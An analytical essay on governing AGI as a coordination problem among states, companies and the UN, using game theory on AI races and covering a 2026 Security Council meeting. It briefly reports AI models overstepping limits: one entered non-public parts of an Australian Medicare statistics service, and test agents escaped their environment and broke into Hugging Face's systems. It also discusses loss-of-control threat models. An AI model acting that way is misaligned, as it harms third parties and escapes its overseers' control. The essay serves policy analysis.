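# Governing AGI as a management problem: how hard it is to coordinate governments, companies and the UN, and what success could bring

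## The claim that nothing has been harder to manage

Governing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean using laws, treaties, institutions and company rules to direct how it is developed and used. AGI is artificial intelligence that equals or surpasses human performance on most cognitive tasks. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Each government has legal power over those companies only within its own borders. The United Nations gives governments a place to negotiate but cannot command the most powerful of them. Governing AGI worldwide therefore requires coordinating parties that do not answer to one another.

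Jerome Glenn, an American futurist with more than fifty years in the field, thinks nothing has been harder to manage than AGI. He runs the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, D.C. that works through more than 70 local groups, which it calls nodes (Millennium Project, 2025). In *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn also writes that if people manage AGI well, it could bring great advances in medicine, education and longevity and help reverse global warming.

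### From "could be" to "is", and then to "may be"

*Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the Millennium Project in April 2024, reports the results of a Real-Time Delphi, an online expert survey whose participants can see each other's answers and revise their own until it closes. Its summary includes the claim that governing AGI "could be the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced". The survey's twelve questions were about rules and institutions, and none asked participants to compare AGI with an earlier problem, so the claim is a judgement by Glenn and his team rather than something the participants voted on.

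Glenn still used "could be" in September 2024, when he announced the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), which 230 people signed. By the following spring, he had written in *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, an essay for the journal *Horizons*, that governing AGI "is" the most complex, difficult management problem. Di Berardo (2025) quoted the new wording on 22 May in *Why AGI Should be A Top Priority for the World*. Glenn used "is" again that November in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which notes that its views are the author's alone, and once more in January (Glenn, 2026). In March the wording became "will be". In August the Millennium Project (2026) used "may be" when it announced a new 169-page study, though the same announcement calls AGI, without qualification, the most consequential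 and complex issue humanity has ever faced.

Glenn gives no reason for the change of verb in either direction. In the *Horizons* essay, he argues that AGI is harder to manage than atomic energy because uranium cannot rewrite its own atomic code, is not smarter than people, and reacts in ways physicists understand. This argument supports the comparison with atomic energy, but not the word "ever". Glenn observes in the same essay that people have known the dangers of global warming for decades and still have no international system to turn it around, which makes global warming at least a candidate for the hardest problem to manage.

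Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and author of a standard AI textbook, gave the claim much of its credibility. On the title page of the April 2024 report, he quotes the "could be" sentence with approval and adds that creating AGI systems before solving the problem would be "a fatal mistake for human civilization" and that "No entity has the right to make that mistake". He endorses Glenn's superlative only as something that "could be" true. His added warning is about the consequences of failure, and it could be right even if the superlative is false, because an easy problem can still be disastrous to get wrong.

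In the autumn of 2024, the claim reached the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of former Assembly presidents that takes no decisions for the UN. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on the futurist David Wood's blog, dw2 (2025), likens the Council to Britain's House of Lords. In *Mini Trip Report Korea*, Glenn (2024) writes that the Council invited him to its meeting in Seoul, decided there to form a group on AGI, and asked him to help shape the resulting document. He later chaired a panel of nine that included Russell; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning; and Lan Xue, who chairs a Chinese national committee on AI governance.

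The panel's report, published in May 2025, does not make this claim in its main text. In the Spanish edition, the UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*, the claim appears only in the annexed terms of reference, as what "could be" the most difficult management challenge humanity has faced. In the main text, the panel says more modestly that governing AGI is far more complex than governing nuclear energy, and asks the Assembly to consider four measures, including a framework convention and a study of a new agency. Some of the press missed these distinctions. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented the former presidents' document as a warning from the United Nations.

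Something similar happened in March 2026, when the Club of Rome, an association known for its work on long-term global risks, asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. Its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* backs the panel's report and repeats the promised benefits, but doesn't rank the problem against any other. Glenn, who signed the letter, makes that ranking in the Club of Rome's press statement, *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). The panel members and the letter's signatories therefore endorsed the urgency and the benefits, but the claim that nothing has been harder to manage comes from Glenn, with Russell approving its mildest form.

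### Three kinds of AI, three stages of AGI

Glenn sorts AI into three kinds. Narrow AI serves limited purposes, such as reading scans or driving a car. AGI can take on many unfamiliar problems at least as well as a person. Superintelligence far exceeds human ability in nearly every field and, in Glenn's account, sets its own goals, beyond human control. He insists on these distinctions because he thinks each kind needs different rules, and he complains that almost every existing agreement deals with narrow AI.

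The boundary between narrow AI and AGI has moved, though. Glenn's earlier paper for the UN, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, described narrow AI as software with a single specific purpose. By 2024 he also applied the term to chatbots that write essays and computer code, and by 2025 he had put AI agents in a grey area next to AGI. The panel's report contains two definitions of AGI. The introduction defines it by performance alone, as a system that matches or surpasses people on most cognitive tasks. The annex acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted, then describes a system that can also edit its own code and act autonomously.

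In May 2026 Glenn found a way to keep both. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the UNCPGA, divides AGI into stages:

- Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. By this definition, Glenn notes, some people hold that AGI has already arrived.
- Mid AGI rewrites its own code and so improves itself repeatedly. Glenn thinks developers could achieve this in two to five years, and that without regulation it might be impossible to turn off.
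- Later AGI is the passage to superintelligence, which Glenn places beyond human control.

What a treaty has to govern, and who must take part, depends on which stage of AGI it covers. For early AGI, it would govern products that companies may already be selling to the public, and the parties would include everyone who uses them. For mid AGI, it would govern a research process inside the computing centres of a few frontier developers, the companies or state bodies that train the most capable models of their time. Fewer parties matter at that stage, but outsiders can see much less of what they do. Glenn expects nothing to be left to govern at the last stage, which is why he wants action on the earlier ones. The stage also affects Russell's condition that the problem be solved before anyone creates AGI. If early AGI exists, that deadline has passed, but Glenn's estimate leaves a few years before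 self-improving systems. Others, such as Aguirre (2025) in *Keep the Future Human*, want to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence altogether and build other things instead.

### Managing without a manager

Glenn likes to compare narrow AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult, with humanity as the parent who gradually loses control. The comparison conveys how hard it is to control a machine, but it leaves out most of the work of governance, which is getting governments, companies and the UN to agree.

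*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) adopts a definition of AI governance as the ability to "direct, manage and monitor" an organisation's AI activities. If two teams in one firm are building rival versions of a product, and each skips safety tests to stay ahead of the other, their manager can order both to stop. She can also read their files to check that they have stopped and dismiss anyone who carries on, without either team's consent. When the rivals are the United States and China, or two companies with different owners, no one can order both to stop or has a right to see their files, and no one can dismiss a state. A government can still command companies, but only those on its own territory.

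Above that level, only coordination remains, which means bringing the actions of independent parties into line so that each finds the joint result acceptable. The tools are persuasion, payment, exclusion from something valuable, and verification that the parties are keeping their word. The UNCPGA panel accepts this limit when it lists "creating incentives for compliance" among the purposes of UN governance, whereas a manager would simply require compliance.

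Coordination on AI is thin so far. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's expert advisory body on AI, identifies a "global governance deficit" and notes that compliance is often voluntary. Slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, track seven international AI initiatives dating from 2019 to 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Some of the initiatives had fixed memberships, so non-participation reflects a lack of invitations as much as refusals. Even so, most of the seven produced only statements of principle, and a binding treaty would require much more of countries.

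Because no single body is in charge of governing AGI, the fair comparisons are with other problems that sovereign states had to solve together. The Moon landing was enormously complicated, but it isn't a fair comparison because one agency ran the programme with one government's money.

### How far the problem is wicked

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called problems that resist this sort of orderly management "wicked". They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves, where the task is clear and everyone can tell when it is finished. They listed ten properties of wicked problems. *Position* (2026) turns the list into a diagnostic and treats wickedness as a matter of degree. That approach suits AGI governance, which has some of the properties fully, others partly, and one only doubtfully.

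The problem of governing AGI has no definitive formulation. People who disagree about what AGI is will disagree about what governing it would achieve. Experts also disagree about which risks should come first. Glenn's slides of May 2026 quote Bengio as saying that most members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI worry much more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about loss of control. He describes "pushback" against anything more hypothetical, both from ordinary academics and from members with ties to industry. The 193 UN member governments are unlikely to agree easily on which problem comes first if the experts on one panel cannot.

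Governing AGI also has no stopping rule, a point at which the work is done. A system that can rewrite itself may no longer be the system that passed its test, so Glenn's earlier UN paper called for continuous auditing instead of an annual inspection. Rittel and Webber thought social problems normally have no such end point, and that people at best "re-solve" them over and over. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies this idea to AI safety, where many actors with different norms have a say in what counts as a solution.

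Two more of the ten properties concern mistakes. Every attempt at a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", because it changes the world and nobody can undo it, and the planner has "no right to be wrong". Russell's sentence about a mistake that no entity has the right to make closely resembles the second property. The first applies less to today's systems, because regulators can learn from their faults by trial and error, but they may not get another try with a system that nobody can switch off.

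It is doubtful that governing AGI is a unique kind of problem. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the capabilities, scale and speed of AI are new but argues that the structural challenge is "not novel at all". People have long had to intervene in ecosystems, economies and public health, where effects feed back on their causes and those affected adapt. The paper's own case, student dropout in engineering at one Argentine university, is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The general point still holds, and it counts against Glenn's claim, because people already have some experience of what fails when a problem has a familiar structure.

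*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) goes further and argues that AI's hard problems are not wicked once someone states them precisely, because people can then test proposed solutions. This is persuasive for the technical parts, since people can check whether a system obeys a command to stop or whether a data centre holds the number of chips its owner declared. But a treaty would also have to deal with how much risk is worth running for a cure and who should own the proceeds, and tests can't answer those questions.

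Even if governing AGI is a wicked problem, that does not make it the hardest problem anyone has had to manage. Rittel and Webber's own examples of wicked problems include choosing the route of a freeway and adjusting a tax rate, so a problem can be wicked without being anywhere near the hardest in history. Comparing difficulty requires more precise criteria.

### What would show the claim true or false

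Glenn makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that coordinating the governance of AGI is exceptionally hard, harder than the global agreements states have attempted before. The second is that success would be worth the effort. Showing that AI can help doctors or teachers isn't enough to support the second claim, because that help might come from narrow AI anyway or arrive without worldwide coordination.

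For difficulty, six measures allow AGI to stand beside earlier cases.

1. The number of parties whose consent an agreement needs. This means those whose refusal would defeat it, which can be far fewer than those it affects. A universal convention on AGI needs nearly every state; a halt to self-improving systems might need only a few governments and the frontier developers under them.
2. The gain from defecting, that is, from breaking the rule or staying outside it while others comply. Glenn quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world". A party that believes this sees the largest gain there could be.
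3. The visibility of defection: how likely the others are to notice, and how soon. A speaker from the former leadership of the US Defense Department, in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, contrasts nuclear weapons, which need enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures, with AGI, which needs computing power, electricity and expertise, available at dozens of sites.
4. The time available, set against the time an agreement takes. In his earlier UN paper Glenn allowed ten, twenty or more years to create and ratify an AGI treaty and set up a system to govern under it. His slides of 2026 put self-improving AGI two to five years away. On his own figures, even the quickest treaty would come at least five years late.
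5. Agreement on the facts, meaning how far the parties share a view of what the danger is and how likely it is. Bengio's account of the UN panel suggests that they share rather little.
6. The reversibility of failure: whether the parties could repair the damage and try again. The UNCPGA panel puts irreversible consequences first on its list of what may follow if the Assembly does nothing.

The fourth and fifth measures are linked. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that by the time anyone properly understands what AI systems can do and what effects they have, it may be too late to intervene. Governments must either act early, while they still disagree about the danger, or wait until the facts are clearer and use up the time they need for a treaty.

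The six measures also have no common unit. If AGI turned out worse than every earlier case on all of them, "the most difficult ever" would be true. If it is worse on time and reversibility but needs fewer consenting parties than climate change, the ranking depends on how much weight each measure deserves, and reasonable people could rank the two problems either way.

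## Why parties that all fear a bad outcome may still race

A developer that slows down to test its systems makes everyone a little safer, but only that developer is held back by the delay. A rival that carries on may take its customers or, if the rivals are states, gain a military lead. If every developer reasons this way, they all race, and together they run a risk that none of them wanted. This is a collective action problem, in which each party, by doing what is best for itself, helps produce a result that is worse for all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing and failed coordination as "risk amplifiers" because they make other dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, more likely and more severe.

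Whether the parties can stop depends on what each would do if it knew the others would hold back, and what it would do if it knew they wouldn't. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, distinguishes three cases:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays better whatever the other party does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Each party gains by breaking a promise of restraint, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise.
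- In an assurance game, each party prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Some writers call this a trust dilemma, a coordination game or a stag hunt. Joint restraint is stable once the parties trust each other, but so is a race once they don't.
- Where restraint dominates, holding back pays better whatever the other does, and the parties need no agreement at all.

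### An example with numbers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If both hold back or both race, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both hold back, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. In a catastrophe, neither developer gets any of the prize, and each loses a further amount, L. These numbers are illustrative.

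If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, each party can expect (1 − *p*) × share − *p* × L. That gives four possible results:

- both hold back: 0.98 × 50 − 0.02L = 49 − 0.02L
- it races alone: 0.85 × 90 − 0.15L = 76.5 − 0.15L
- it holds back alone: 0.85 × 10 − 0.15L = 8.5 − 0.15L
- both race: 0.80 × 50 − 0.20L = 40 − 0.20L

If the other developer holds back, racing brings in 27.5 more from the prize but adds 13 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 0.13L, so racing is better when L is below about 212. If the other developer races, racing too brings in 31.5 more and adds only 5 points of risk, so it is better when L is below 630. Both developers do better if they both hold back than if they both race, whatever the value of L. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is below about 212, an assurance game between there and 630, and a game in which restraint is the dominant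 strategy above 630.

| Cost of catastrophe (L) | Both hold back | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 | 61.5 | −6.5 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 400 | 41 | 16.5 | −51.5 | −40 | Assurance game |
| 1,000 | 29 | −73.5 | −141.5 | −160 | Restraint dominates |

The upper threshold is so high because a developer achieves little by holding back alone. If its rival races, a developer that holds back gives up most of its share of the prize and only cuts the risk from 20% to 15%. Even a developer that thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as the whole prize is good will race if it expects its rival to.

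### What the parties believe about the risk

The parties can't observe L or the probabilities, so they act on their beliefs about them. If both developers in the assurance game with L at 400 come to believe that each probability is half as large, racing alone is worth 53.25 and joint restraint 45.5. They are then back in a prisoner's dilemma, although neither the prize nor the harm has changed.

The two parties may also disagree about the danger, and one party's low estimate is enough to start a race. If one developer puts L at 100 and the other puts it at 400, the confident developer will race whatever its rival does. The worried developer would hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same, but it can't, so it races too.

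Governments therefore face different tasks depending on what the parties believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties for racing or payments for restraint. In an assurance game, they have to give each party good reason to expect the other to comply. Convincing evidence about the risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, which is easier to resolve.

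Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, find the same switch between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game in a model of two countries. Each country chooses between keeping a baseline pace and accelerating with less attention to risk. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of reaching AGI first from 50% to 80%, and that coming first is worth 100 points more than coming second. Accelerating then gains the country 30 points on average. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm from accelerating is below 30 points, and in an assurance game if it is above 30. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race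 could create conditions for cooperation.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the probability of catastrophe at which the race becomes an assurance game. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10% chance is enough. If it would be 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more.

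A commenter on the post objected that winning may be worth more than this reasoning assumes, because superintelligence that arrives soon could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Longer life is also one of the benefits Glenn expects, so the benefits he describes may themselves make coordination harder. In the worked example, doubling the prize doubles both thresholds, so the more people believe in the promised benefits, the more they must fear a catastrophe before restraint becomes stable.

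### More rivals and more information

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety, which is the share of possible precautions it takes. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins while taking 70% of the possible precautions has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

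The danger depends on how many teams there are, how much they mind losing to one another, and what they know. Suppose each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team gets from dropping all its precautions. The model's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
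|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that less enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

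More surprisingly, teams are safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. When everyone knows, a leading team that sees a close rival behind it drops precautions to stay in front. This is compatible with the lesson of the assurance game, where parties need to know whether a rival is keeping its word, not how close it is to success. An inspector who enters a data centre to check compliance may well learn both.

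Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, replaced the sliding scale of precautions with a choice between pausing and racing, and assumed that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They also let one state be ahead of the other. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt that someone can build superintelligence, their formulas make a joint pause stable once the harm from losing control reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, pausing is best whatever the other state does. Both thresholds fall if winning brings less of an advantage.

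When one state is ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A treaty that satisfies the leader may therefore fail because of the state behind.

Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. The letters and polls show alarm among researchers and the public, but the model depends on how governments weigh that alarm against winning. Founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than pausing would be. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

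### Five conditions for a lasting failure

The most direct argument that AI is harder to coordinate than earlier dangers comes from Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Ali Dasdan, a consultant in California, wanted to know why people still work long hours when each hour produces so much more than it did in 1930, and concluded that the AI race has the same structure. Dasdan calls a problem of this kind a "structural tragedy" and looks for five conditions:

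1. Several independent parties make their own decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each party chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every party would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Something stands in the way of enforcing an agreement: there is no central authority, for example, or breaches are hard to detect.

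The third and fourth conditions together define a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan proves that when both hold, the only stable outcome of a single round is that everyone races. The fifth condition concerns whether the parties can escape this outcome over time.

Parties can keep to an agreement not to race even in a prisoner's dilemma if they meet repeatedly, because each can respond to a breach by racing in later rounds. Dasdan derives an exact condition for this. With the numbers above and L at 100, a developer gains 14.5 in the round when it breaks the agreement and loses 27 in every later round. If the other side always notices a breach, the agreement holds as long as each party values the next round at least 35% as much as the present one. If the other side notices only one breach in ten, the threshold rises to 84%.

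This reasoning fits AGI poorly, though, because AGI is reached only once and, as Abraham and colleagues point out, there may be no later round in which to punish anyone. In their model, restraint therefore depends on what countries gain before AGI arrives. It is easiest to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and a slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime. This suggests that governments would find an agreement easier to keep if they made it early.

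Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions. A developer might capture the whole market by racing while others wait, and risks falling behind for good if it waits while they race. Yet everyone would prefer joint restraint, because a catastrophe would harm the winner too, nobody knows in advance who will win, and rivals may copy or steal a lead. No world authority can enforce an agreement, and developers can copy software instantly.

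Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds that most of them make AI harder to coordinate on. The most important difference is that the weapons were valuable mainly to armies, whereas AI is also valuable to the whole economy. A government that limited military AI would have to limit commercial AI as well, because both use the same models and chips. AI also has no close substitute, and a lead in it brings prestige, whereas chemical weapons bring disgrace. Finally, governments negotiated the main weapons treaties after they had seen the weapons used, but they would need rules for AGI before anyone deployed it.

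Dasdan turns these arguments into a ranking by grading ten problems from low to extreme on each condition and combining the grades into an index. Governing AGI scores 3,981, while climate change, nuclear rivalry and bank runs score 1,000 each. This is weak support for Glenn's claim that nothing has been harder to manage. Dasdan chose the grades, and each step up the scale multiplies a score by ten, so an average difference of 0.6 of a grade produces the fourfold gap. AGI gets the top grade for the incentive to defect, the size of the collective loss and the difficulty of enforcement. If each of these were one grade lower, AGI would tie with climate change. A large collective loss also raises the index even though, as Dasdan acknowledges, it can make cooperation easier to sustain by giving each party more to lose.

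Dasdan acknowledges that, for AI, the claims that each party always does better by racing and that everyone would prefer joint restraint rest on informal argument, without any estimate of the payoffs, and that the race may be an assurance game instead. The claim that the failure would last is also a hypothesis, though versions of the paper before November 2026 presented it as part of the theorem. Dasdan also names evidence that would count against the analysis, such as a voluntary and verifiable pause of at least a year by the major developers.

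### The case for calling it a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, deny that racing always pays better, at least for superintelligence. They start from the beliefs of those who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. From these beliefs they derive three dangers for the state that races:

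- A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished.
- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control.
- The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

A state that understood all this would rather both sides held back than win alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 2 for a state that races alone, 1 each if both race, and 0 for a state that holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will also hold back. They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

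How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back depends on how much worse a race is than restraint. In the worked example, a developer with L at 400 should hold back if it is at least 32% sure that its rival will too. With L at 250, which is still an assurance game, it has to be at least 79% sure. A treaty that works when governments are frightened could therefore collapse if they are only worried.

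Another of their examples shows how a race can start when rivals don't trust each other. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States abstains, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. A government can take the danger seriously and have no desire for supremacy, yet still race because it thinks abstaining is more likely to lead to disaster than building.

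Dasdan agrees with Katzke and Futerman that mutual fear can keep a race going. They differ on whether joint restraint would also be stable, which depends on beliefs that neither paper measures. Katzke and Futerman limit their optimism about restraint to superintelligence. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because AI's civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. Their argument therefore best fits the later stages in Glenn's scheme and is less useful for early AGI.

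### Whose effort counts

The upper threshold in the worked example depends on how much one party can achieve by holding back alone. Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, uses a similar question to sort global public goods, which benefit everyone and from which nobody can be excluded. His examples in the Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) include deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio and mitigating climate change, and each of these represents a different kind:

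- Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort. One capable country can do it for everyone, and has good reason to, since it would save itself.
- Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link. If the virus keeps circulating in one country, it can return to all the others.
- Mitigating climate change depends on the total effort. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so every cut helps a little and each country is tempted to leave the cutting to others.

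Preventing the release of a system that nobody can control is mostly a weakest-link good, because one reckless developer is enough to endanger everyone. But the only links are those able to build such a system, currently a handful of frontier developers and the governments with authority over them. That makes the task smaller than eradicating polio, which depends on every country. The number of links will grow if the cost of building such systems falls.

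The kind of good also determines which game the parties play. Suppose that in the worked example a single racer brings the full 20% risk, so that safety depends entirely on the weakest link. The parties are then in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below about 128 and in an assurance game above that. Restraint never dominates, because holding back alone does not reduce the risk. If each developer's restraint instead removes an equal 9 points of risk, as with a total-effort good, there is no assurance game. The parties are in a prisoner's dilemma when L is below about 346, and restraint dominates above that. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe therefore arises because restraint is worth so little unless the other side joins in.

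Reducing the everyday harms from AI already on sale, such as fraud and accidents, is closer to a total-effort good. Each country that tests products and punishes misuse reduces the total harm somewhat, but none can eliminate it alone. A body set up to reduce these harms would seek broad participation, while one set up to prevent a runaway system would most need a few particular governments.

Finding a reliable method for keeping advanced AI under control would come closest to a single best effort, because one laboratory or government could pay for the research and publish the result for everyone. But unlike deflecting an asteroid, which protects every country even if only one acts, a safety method protects people only if every frontier developer uses it. Protection therefore still depends on the weakest link, and each developer is tempted to skip the method if it slows development. Dasdan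 similarly argues that safety research can make a race less harmful without removing the pressure to race.

Barrett's talk also gives the example of international time, which is much easier to coordinate because a country gains by using the same system as everyone else. Shared formats for safety tests and incident reports would work similarly. Lecture slides on a 2016 article by Barrett, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), summarise his view that states struggle to enforce cooperation but can coordinate their actions relatively easily. Governments will therefore probably agree on common standards for AGI well before they agree on limits, and success with the standards would be weak evidence that the limits will follow.

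## What governments control and what they will agree to

A government has authority over the frontier developers on its territory. It can require a licence for training or releasing a system, ban some systems outright, and prosecute executives who ignore the rules. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to use these powers immediately. He wants governments to require licences before both development and release, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and close their markets to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements.

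A country can pass such laws without waiting for a treaty, but their effect depends on where the developers are. An American licensing law would cover most of the frontier developers outside China, while a Norwegian one would cover almost none. Norway could still keep an unlicensed system off its market, but that would give no protection against harm that occurs before the system goes on sale.

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service that were not open to the public, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australian rules for products sold in Australia would not have covered an exercise inside an American company.

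The other powers of governments are just as uneven:

| Power | What a government can do with it | Who can use it to most effect |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and prohibition | Stop a company from training or releasing a system | The United States and China, home to most frontier developers |
| Export control | Keep advanced chips, or the machines that make them, out of another country | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
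| Market exclusion | Keep an unsafe product off sale | Any government, but mainly those with large markets |
| Taxing and buying | Make risky work more expensive, or buy only from companies that meet safety conditions | Governments with large economies and budgets |
| Treaty-making | Promise restraint to other states under international law | Any state, though only those with frontier developers have much restraint to promise |

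Export control reaches furthest across borders, because training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and only a few places can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. South Korean firms supply much of the memory. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The government of any of these countries could hold up the supply, but none can decide what a developer does with the chips it already has.

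The United States uses this power against China. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under an American licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, partly to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in third countries when they could not import the chips.

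Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, acknowledges that China has ordered few H200 chips while it builds its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. A weakness of export control is that each refused licence gives the other country another reason to make its own chips, and once it can, the licences no longer restrain it.

### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

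At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes three kinds of effort under way at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China, and new UN processes open to every member.

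The Security Council, whose 15 members deal with threats to international peace, also discussed AI on 23 September. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Four people briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to the company's count, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

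The executives asked for international cooperation, including common standards for testing models. Bengio rejected the companies' argument that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices". He said that companies claiming they would slow down if they could are able to do so.

The French government argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and about biological and chemical weapons, which would make it a matter for the Security Council. The foreign minister, Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, report for Xinhua, China's state news agency, that he urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, put more weight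 on governments' own duty to ensure that AI is safe, that AI companies are transparent, and that countries are better protected against accidents. He said that people would get AI's huge benefits only if it was regulated.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. He warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In his speech to the General Assembly the day before, Donald Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes both that remark and his promise to "encourage it, not rein it in".

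Kratsios had already taken this position a year earlier, when he rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies at a Council meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. His 2026 remarks still allow for governments to talk, provided the talks don't lead to common rules.

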